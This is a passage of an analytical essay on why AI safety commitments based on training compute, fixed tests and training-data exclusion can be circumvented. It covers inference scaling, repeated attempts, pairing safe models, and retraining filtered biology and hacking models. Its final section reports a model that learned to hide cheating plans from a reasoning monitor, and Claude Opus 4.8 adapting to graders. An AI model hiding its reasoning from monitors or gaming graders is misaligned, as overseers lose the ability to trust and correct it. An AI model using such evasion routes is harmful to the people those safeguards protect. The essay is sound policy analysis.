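| Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Organising copies of a model into an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |

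A technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute is enough to get around a compute threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the EU threshold. If fine-tuning improves it by a factor of 5, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, at least on the tasks the fine-tuning helps with. The fine-tuning adds perhaps 1% to the total compute. More generally, if a rule limits training compute to T and other techniques are worth a factor of G, the rule allows performance up to that of a model trained with about G × T. Because the limit stays the same while G grows, the rule allows better performance over time.

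These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose tests may have overstated the techniques' benefits. The gains are also often narrow. One method of training models to follow instructions improved that skill as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. A very high figure can mean only that extra training compute barely helps with that task. So G has no single value, and a developer would have to estimate it separately for each danger.

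### Longer reasoning at run time

In 2023, most of the techniques in the study added little to the cost of running a model. Developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering, which uses far more inference compute. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this "threatens to break" the approach of regulating by training compute.

Ord cites research in which a tenfold increase in inference often helped as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in initial training compute. He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then uses 10,000 times as much inference (four tenfold increases), it performs like a model trained with

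10²⁴ × 10^(0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

or roughly 10²⁷. The exact exchange rate matters little here. At the low end of the range, the result is 10²⁶ FLOP, still ten times the EU line.

The calculation assumes that the model can make use of the extra computing. Ord notes that many techniques stop benefiting from more inference beyond some point, and doubts that a GPT-4-level model could have made use of 100,000 times its normal amount. But developers were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference as its smallest reasoning model.

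Newer measurements support this for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to let models use many more tokens than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved some tasks, about 8% of the institute's set, only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold.

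AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the most capable models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours, without further training. In another test, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

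More inference compute helps little on some tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of problems outside hacking. On research-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 12 percentage points, though the set had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. On medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one improved scores by 0.3 points. On one set of software problems, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. A limit on training compute therefore protects less well against some dangers than against others, and hacking seems to be among the worst cases.

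### Ordinary competition is enough

Developers adopted longer reasoning as another way to improve their products, not to get around the EU's threshold. According to Ord, reports from unnamed employees in late 2024 suggested that much larger initial training runs were bringing only modest gains. Bengio and colleagues report that additional inference has since brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, all of which customers pay for.

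Developers' motives affect which remedies could work. A regulator could investigate and punish deliberate evasion of a rule, but there is nobody to punish if developers are just improving their products. In that case, honest staff may not notice that a prohibition no longer prevents what it was meant to prevent.

New techniques may also come from people outside the developer that made the promise. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, while fine-tuning a model for a new technique sometimes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the original training. A customer, a university group or a hobbyist could therefore add a dangerous ability to a model that was below every threshold when its developer tested it.

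The premise that competition leads to dangerous capabilities is strongest for hacking and for AI research itself. Companies sell models that write code and find bugs, so they have a strong reason to improve the skills that hackers need. The commercial pressure is weaker for biological weapons because nobody sells help with them, though models can still get better at giving such help as their general reasoning and laboratory knowledge improve.

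Even if all four premises hold, assurance falls over time only if the uncovered routes keep improving and nobody updates the description. There is evidence that the routes are improving. In AISI's hacking tests, newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones did, and the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the large budget than at the small one. But Bengio and colleagues find that larger training runs still improve models too. A model's training compute is therefore still evidence of what it can do, though weaker than it was in 2023.

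### One attempt or a hundred

Substitution can defeat a test as well as a threshold. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended network in 2% of its attempts. A test that allows one attempt will miss this ability 98% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The model is the same in both cases, but the attacker has replaced skill with repetition.

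| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost at $10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $10 |
| 5 | 10% | $50 |
| 50 | 64% | $500 |
| 100 | 87% | $1,000 |
| 200 | 98% | $2,000 |

AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt, with each attempt limited to 50 million tokens. At that price, the attacker would spend an average of $500 per successful break-in.

Testers often make several attempts at a task, but not as many as 100. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues made five per task in each setting. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, all five attempts will fail about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one success, testers would need 149 attempts. Making that many attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks in AISI's set would cost about $106,000 per model. A large developer could afford that, but the cost grows quickly with more models, longer tasks and larger budgets.

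The figure of 87% depends on several assumptions.

Treating attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time, can be misleading because a 2% average can hide large differences between targets. Suppose the model has a 4% chance against half of all networks and no chance against the rest. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen network have only a 49% chance of at least one success. If the model can always break into 2% of networks and never into the others, repeated attempts against the same network don't increase the chance of success.

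An attacker can try again after a failure when the target is a copy of some software on their own computer. But on a live hospital network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, and in a laboratory, a failed attempt uses up materials and weeks of work.

**The attacker can recognise a success.** If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce two successes on average. An attacker who cannot tell which attempts succeeded, and can use only one, still has a 2% chance. Even an imperfect check helps a great deal. If it accepts every success and wrongly accepts 2% of failures, about four attempts will pass, and about two of those will be successes.

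In much of hacking, successful attempts are easy to recognize because an exploit either opens the system or does not. AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that Davidson and colleagues discuss, used a similar check. It wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. A small version with a million candidates per problem outperformed a larger one with a thousand, although training the larger one took about 100 times as much computing power.

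McFadyen and colleagues directly tested how much it helps a model to know when an answer is right. The model could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition it learned each time whether its answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On expert-level academic questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. On programming tasks in a command-line environment, feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because a model can run its own code and see whether it works.

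In the medical conversations, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The study usually scored the best answer in a run, but someone who cannot judge the answers would not know which one to choose. The example therefore fits hacking well, but it fits biology much less well because checking a result there may require an experiment.

### What Anthropic changed in 2024

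Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing interval to catch gains made after training, such as those from fine-tuning and tools. It also fixed parts of the test method, including the 1% budget for elicitation and the sixfold safety margin.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these details with general requirements. Testers now had to match the effort it expected from potential attackers and informally estimate how further research would affect the results. Anthropic explained in its changelog that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". It also stopped using tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks or be too cautious, and required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

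Anthropic also published a review of its first year, in which it wrote that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues had described both techniques in 2023, and had estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone improved results on many tests more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. In one domain, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

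Anthropic considered it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical blog post, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team said that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to change the outcome. The safety margin had made up for the weak tests, but it can do so only while models are far from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of them.

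The new rule still required a comprehensive assessment when a model met the compute trigger, but otherwise required one only after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

A separate trigger for these gains was sensible, because the company defined effective compute by a model's performance after initial training alone. But elapsed time is a crude substitute for measuring the gains. Suppose that a month after an assessment, somebody publishes a method that raises a model's success rate at hacking from 2% to 30%. Effective compute has not changed, so the next comprehensive assessment could be five months away unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders one sooner. The assessment had to leave some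 room for later improvements, but only "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques, and an early test would matter most after such an advance.

Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six is hard to reconcile with the admission that methods become outdated quickly. However, Anthropic had completed its latest tests three days late, and found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often instead of testing well. A thorough test every six months may reveal more than two hurried ones. The blog post called the new rule weaker than the original, and objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due.

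The policy no longer has a compute trigger. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. In principle, this covers gains from any source. But a new technique could make an already released model more dangerous without a new release, and Anthropic would apparently not have to cover that until the next regular report.

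### Objections

Many thresholds are already defined by results. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, applies whether a model reaches it through a large training run or long reasoning. A critic could therefore say that the argument against named prohibitions applies only to tests and triggers.

Even a well-worded capability threshold has an effect only after something prompts a test and the test detects the ability. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, a model that met neither of the two triggers for testing needed no further testing, however well the company had worded its thresholds. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts may meet the definition of a dangerous capability and still look harmless in a test with five attempts. A well-worded threshold therefore moves the weakness from the promise to the testing, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

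Another objection is that limits based on technique are easier to check. An outsider can verify how much computing power a training run used, but experts may disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" a novice. Ord accepts that adding inference to a compute threshold would lose much of this clarity, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but it would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

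Rules applied at run time also have weaknesses. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Ansari concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen. That seems right, provided that a low figure is never taken as proof of safety. The screen must also be set well below the level of concern, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for safety measures in general. How far below depends on how much other techniques can add. If they have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP should become 2 × 10²⁴, which is manageable. But if 10,000 times as much inference has the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 630, as Ord's rule implies, the limit should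 be about 1.6 × 10²². That is lower than the training compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the screen would cover far too many harmless systems to be useful.

A list with gaps can still make harm more expensive. Someone who has to make 100 attempts pays about $1,000 instead of $10, needs more time, and must have a way to check the results. Ord also points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. This limits harms that depend on scale, such as mass fraud, but does much less to prevent a single catastrophic attack, for which a well-funded group would willingly pay $1,000 or even $100,000. AISI also expects large budgets to become more accessible as the price of tokens falls.

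The extra work for an attacker is most useful when it makes the attack visible. If the attacker uses a model on the developer's own servers, monitoring can detect the pattern left by 100 long attempts to break into the same system, but the developer can't see those attempts if the attacker has a copy of the weights.

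## Leaving a capability out of a model, and how it can return

The most direct way to leave a capability out of a model is to find dangerous material in the training data and remove it before training starts. Refusal training changes only what a model does with its knowledge, so an attacker may still get the model to reveal it. Removing the data is meant to prevent the model from gaining that knowledge in the first place. Some developers of biological models already do this. Evo 2, a genome model that anyone can download, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes such exclusion as the usual protection for models of this kind.

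If the exclusion works, the developer can truthfully say that its model lacks the capability on its own. But people usually use a model as part of a system, which may also include documents in the prompt, a search engine, further training or a second model. A stronger claim is that no system containing the model has the capability, whatever somebody adds within a given budget. This does not follow from the first claim. For example, a model that has never seen a page about hacking might still help to shut down a hospital's network if its user supplies the missing pages.

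### Training a model without the dangerous text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested exclusion by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on different data. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to restore documents that only looked suspicious. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

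The researchers then tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the second version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

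In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker might, by retraining the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text on the excluded subjects over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best of these safeguards. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the other safeguards but did not give the filtered models the excluded knowledge. Companies often retrain models on their own documents, which can unintentionally remove a safeguard that fails under ordinary retraining.

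The team also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. It found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and retraining on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

An attack of ten thousand steps is still small. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. For these models, the 1% budget for further work in Anthropic's 2023 definition would be 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as in the longest attack in the study. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

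### Handing over the missing information

Retraining may not even be necessary to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They asked each question closed-book, so that the model had to rely on memory, and open-book, with the abstract containing the answer included in the prompt. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it.

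A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop the models from using the passage. It also worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person can find it too, so the model may add little danger. That argument is persuasive when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a project requires someone to connect dozens of papers and work out why an attempt failed, because few people can do that reading and reasoning well. The open-book test used single abstracts, so it cannot show how much a filtered model would help with such a project.

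A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by training a model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a restricted library only when a vetted user logs in. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, in which a developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model and deletes that part from the version it releases widely. Both methods let a developer offer a capability to some users and withhold it from others, but only while it keeps the library or the complete model private.

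### Training the capability back in

Biological models offer a more direct test, because their developers excluded data for safety and then published the weights. Black and colleagues retrained a version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that harm people and, as a control, retrained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how far retraining on some viruses carried over to others.

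In March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repeat much of the first experiment. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the work took a weekend and cost about $760.

None of these experiments had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much the exclusion had weakened the model. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison by training their own protein models with and without viral data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

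| Study | What the researchers measured | Before retraining | After retraining | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Perplexity on 12 unseen viruses (lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for the control |
| Black and colleagues | Predicting a dangerous trait in an unseen virus (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Wei and colleagues | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar to a model trained without exclusion |
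| Righetti and colleagues | Perplexity on unseen viruses | 3.60 | 3.09 | None |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | Worse than the unfiltered model | Equal to the unfiltered model | Unfiltered model of the same size |

The Evo 2 evidence is limited. In the studies by Black and Righetti, the model clearly became better at predicting the viruses in its new training data. On unseen viruses, neither its advantage over the control in the first study nor its improvement in the second was statistically significant. Wei and colleagues found that the effect of retraining depended on how closely the new training viruses were related to the excluded one. Retraining on close relatives brought predictions for an excluded virus up to the level of those for harmless sequences in under an hour on one advanced chip. With more distant relatives, much longer retraining improved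 predictions by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another.

Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 already had some of the ability before any retraining. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity and used it to predict the effects of mutations about as well as a comparable model trained on viral data. A test of only the model's ordinary output would not detect this ability. Wei and colleagues call the resulting ability modest and do not consider it readily exploitable. Righetti and colleagues likewise judge the present risk from a retrained Evo 2 to be low, since other public models already perform better.

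The protein experiments give the clearest result because both the filter's effect and its reversal could be measured. On a test of predicting mutations, the unfiltered models' scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest. The filtered models' scores rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much, though on other proteins they gained almost as much as the unfiltered models. Filtering therefore lowered scores on viral proteins more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues report that two other studies from 2026 found the same trend in language models.

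Yet retraining on the missing data closed the gap on both tasks for which the team measured recovery. Retraining even the largest model cost less than $80 and used under 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. By Anthropic's 2023 standard, the filtered protein models therefore had the capability before they were retrained.

Someone without access to the excluded data could still recover a useful part of what the filter had removed. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original shortfall on viral proteins in one set of tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind.

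### Models that are safe one at a time

An attacker can also get the missing part from another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that did not. The attacker split a task, either by hand or automatically with the weak model, then gave the difficult but innocent parts to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. The pairs produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts far more often than either model could alone.

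The strong model in these experiments never had to produce anything harmful. Its developer could have tested it thoroughly and correctly found that it refused every dangerous request. The weak model's developer could also have correctly concluded that its model was too limited to be dangerous.

That study concerned refusals, but the same reasoning applies to exclusion, since one model can supply knowledge that another lacks. The weekend experiment with Evo 2 is a newer example. The coding agent, one company's general-purpose product, provided programming skill, and Evo 2 provided a model of DNA. The agent built the dataset, adapted the software and ran the training without refusing or asking what the work was for, and this partly undid another developer's exclusion.

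The engineer had advantages that Black's team lacked, including published software for retraining Evo 2, so the experiment does not measure how much time the agent saved. Righetti and colleagues still concluded that coding agents almost certainly make such work easier, and they recommended that the agents' developers test for this. Black and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "daisy-chain" problem. When one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, assessing each tool's safety separately can miss what the chain can do.

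### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried exclusion on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to address a different danger, hacking. The model is in the class with about 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot announced plans to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company noticed hacking-related text and bug-hunting tasks in two of the later training stages, removed them from both, and kept the material that teaches general programming.

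Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The ordinary version scored 90.5% and the restricted one 81.0% (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

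The ordinary version therefore gained 57.5 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the restricted version gained 48. Removing the hacking material reduced the improvement by only about a sixth.

The most likely reason is the model's general skill. Finding a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do, running it, noticing when the prediction is wrong, and trying again. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming. The new model also received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model with these skills can work out much of what the removed examples would have taught it.

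Two other explanations may account for part of the result. Maier notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever the base had learned about hacking. The filter may also have missed relevant material. Bengio and colleagues, in a November 2025 update to their report, considered this hard to avoid in very large datasets. Moonshot's scores don't show how much of the result came from these causes and how much came from general skill. Filtering more thoroughly would help if leftover material were the main cause, but it would do little if the skill came from programming.

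Refusals probably do not explain Kimi K3's low score. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, AISI and its American counterpart found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. This test differed from Moonshot's, but the result suggests that Kimi K3 lacked skill that its successor acquired.

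The reduction looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But a second attempt may make up the difference. If attempts were independent, the restricted version would succeed at least once in two attempts about 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt by the ordinary version.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not promise that its models would have no hacking ability, so a model that scores 81% can comply. The limit depends on what other developers' models can do, and it rises whenever another developer advances.

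### What exclusion is still good for

A supporter of exclusion can accept all these results and still argue that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Restoring the capability takes computing power, the right data and enough skill to retrain a model, and each requirement should deter some people.

The cost of computing power deters very few people, as the biological experiments cost from under $80 to about $760. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their evidence comes from five sizes of one kind of model, with a single training run for each, so it is a weak basis for predictions about models a thousand times larger.

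The need for skill is a stronger barrier, but it is weakening. Someone who only downloads a filtered model and asks it questions will not get the missing knowledge. In 2025, recovering it took a team that knew how to retrain a specialised model. By March 2026, an engineer and a coding agent could do much of the work in a weekend. The engineer had worked in AI, so the experiment does not show that a complete beginner could do the same.

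The strongest case for exclusion is that the missing data can be hard to replace. O'Brien and colleagues used biology material from dangerous-knowledge benchmarks that had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suggest that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database it learned from represents decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. Withholding data that is so hard to replace can prevent a capability from being rebuilt when a limit on computing power could not. The genome and protein experiments, by contrast, were cheap partly because the excluded data was already public.

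The evidence for exclusion is therefore strongest for precise knowledge that comes from a small, separable body of material, such as specialised facts about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for such knowledge but does little against toxic language or compliance with harmful instructions. A model doesn't need rare facts to produce abusive text. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish complex harms, such as help with weapons, from simple ones, such as offensive text.

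Hacking is hard to place on either side of that line. It is complex and depends on technical knowledge, but much of that knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming. The restricted Kimi model kept about five-sixths of its gain in hacking, whereas the filtered protein models kept only about a third of theirs on viruses. The two figures measure different things, and Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training. Even so, we would expect this difference if viral proteins can be separated from other subjects and hacking cannot.

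Leaving a capability out also works better when the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders then cannot retrain the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can monitor which documents and tools they connect to it. Once the weights are public, the remaining option is to restrict the data that could be used to retrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues found that withholding data on one group of viruses mostly affected a model's ability to predict that group, so restricting new datasets on especially dangerous viruses might keep a filter effective. Righetti and colleagues also favour such restrictions, with identity checks for researchers who need access. The checks would have to begin before a dataset is published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

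## Defining what is forbidden by its function

If someone restores a filtered model's missing knowledge by retraining it, or by pairing it with a second model, the developer has still kept its promise about the training data. A promise about what people can do with the model would cover both cases. That kind of promise needs a function-based definition, which picks out a forbidden system by what it can bring about. The general form is:

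*any system that enables actor A to bring about result R at cost C, by whatever method.*

For a given system, let c(m) be what A would have to spend to bring about R using method m. The definition covers the system if

min c(m) ≤ C,

where the minimum runs over every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. Fine-tuning, longer reasoning, extra tools and repeated attempts all count as methods. A new technique adds another value of c(m), which can lower the minimum but never raise it. So a new technique can bring a system under the prohibition but cannot take one out.

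The model in the earlier example succeeds in 2% of its break-in attempts, at an average cost of about $500 per success. A prohibition with a cost limit of $10,000 covers this model, even though five test attempts would probably all fail.

How much a system must contribute before a ban applies depends on which actor the ban specifies. A model might cut a professional crew's work from a month to a week and still be useless to a novice. Banning the enabling of novices mainly limits how many people could attack a hospital, while banning the enabling of professionals mainly limits how bad the worst attacks could be.

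The result that a prohibition names determines which methods it covers. A prohibition on shutting down a hospital's network covers attacks that use software flaws, stolen passwords or a fake phone call to a receptionist. A prohibition on writing a working exploit is much easier to test, but it doesn't cover the phone call.

Without a cost limit, the definition would cover almost everything, because an attacker with unlimited time and money could succeed with a search engine. The limit can also include staff, time or failed attempts. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of misusing a model can fall below the limit after its release, even if the model hasn't changed. The model then correctly counts as dangerous under the definition, but a developer that has published the weights can do little about it.

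The word "enables" implies a baseline. A system does not enable a result that the actor could already achieve for less than the specified cost, so a complete definition also states which tools the actor has without the system. The baseline should stay fixed. If five successive models each cut the cost of an attack by 30%, none looks dramatic next to its predecessor, but the fifth has cut the original cost by 83%.

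### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, revised on 26 May 2026, comes close to this form. It covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a world-leading specialist throughout a project, from design to dissemination.

The number of specialists, which Anthropic suggests should be in the hundreds, determines how rare the expertise must be. If it were ten, a model would have to match the very best people in the field, while if it were ten thousand, matching an ordinary senior researcher would be enough. The team's budget of millions of dollars is the cost limit, and the model has to make up the difference in skill between the team's recent PhDs and the specialists. Anthropic gives the team, the 2023 baseline and the number of specialists only as examples, in footnotes, so it could interpret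 each of them differently in a particular case.

The wording it replaced, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was shorter.

| Part | February 2026 | May 2026 | Likely effect on how easily a model meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Easier, because a stronger team needs less from the model |
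| The model's contribution | To "significantly help" | To replace a specialist across the whole project | Harder |
| Result | Potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Easier as time passes |

A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, but not for anything worse, would meet the new threshold but arguably not the old one. So *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's safety documents, isn't quite right to call the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass.

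Still, the change in what the model must contribute probably outweighs the others, because a model can help with a project long before it can replace the person who is hardest to hire. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report supports this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

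In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the change as a clarification. It argued that its reasons for finding earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That would be true of any higher threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that a model below the new threshold is not necessarily below the old one.

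The *Claude Opus 4.8* review also doubts that the lack of a top specialist is what stops people from making such a weapon. In its view, a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, and many smaller barriers together protect the world. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers the specialist route a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

A model can make the world more dangerous without meeting the threshold. If a team already employs a specialist, a model that cuts the team's work from five years to five months has not replaced anyone, so it falls outside the threshold. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how far its models might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise.

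A threshold in the general form would leave out the specialist. It might cover any system that lets a team with a few million dollars cause an event on the scale of COVID-19, by any method, if the same team could not have done so with the AI of 2023. This would close the gap, but testers would have to consider every barrier between the team and the weapon instead of one. Anthropic's version covers less, but experts can at least try to assess whether a system meets it.

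### Two promises about readable reasoning

The same choice arises with safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can make this monitoring less effective. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave them out and often kept cheating.

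A developer could restrict its methods by promising not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. It could instead commit to a result by promising not to use a model unless monitors can detect unsafe behaviour at a stated rate. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal that developers show their models to be monitorable is closer to the second promise.

Suppose the next model does most of its reasoning in internal numbers rather than words. The developer can easily keep the promise about method, since there is hardly any written reasoning to reward or punish, but its overseers can no longer read what the model is planning. Under the promise about results, the developer may not use the new model until some other monitor works, such as one that reads the model's internal activity. It may then go ahead without rewriting the promise.

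A model's written reasoning may already be incomplete. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in unintended ways. Its internal activity suggested that it was adapting to the grader in about 0.5% of episodes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* compares the two figures and cautions that the higher one depends on how Anthropic worded the question and includes cases the company considers benign.

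The promise about method has the advantage that training records can show whether the developer kept it, even when a breach was unintentional. Thezvi's review of the August 2026 Risk Report has a section on training that accidentally exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Such a promise would make that kind of accident a breach.

To test the promise about results, staff plant unsafe behaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. The monitors must catch 59 planted cases in a row for testers to be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such cases. Even then, planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. A developer could also train the model against the monitor, which might teach the model to hide unsafe behaviour instead of behaving well. The test is therefore reliable only if the developer also keeps the promise about method, so a developer would do well to make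 both promises.

### How the law deals with substances nobody has listed

Chemists can make new substances faster than lawmakers can list them, so the law has faced this problem for decades.

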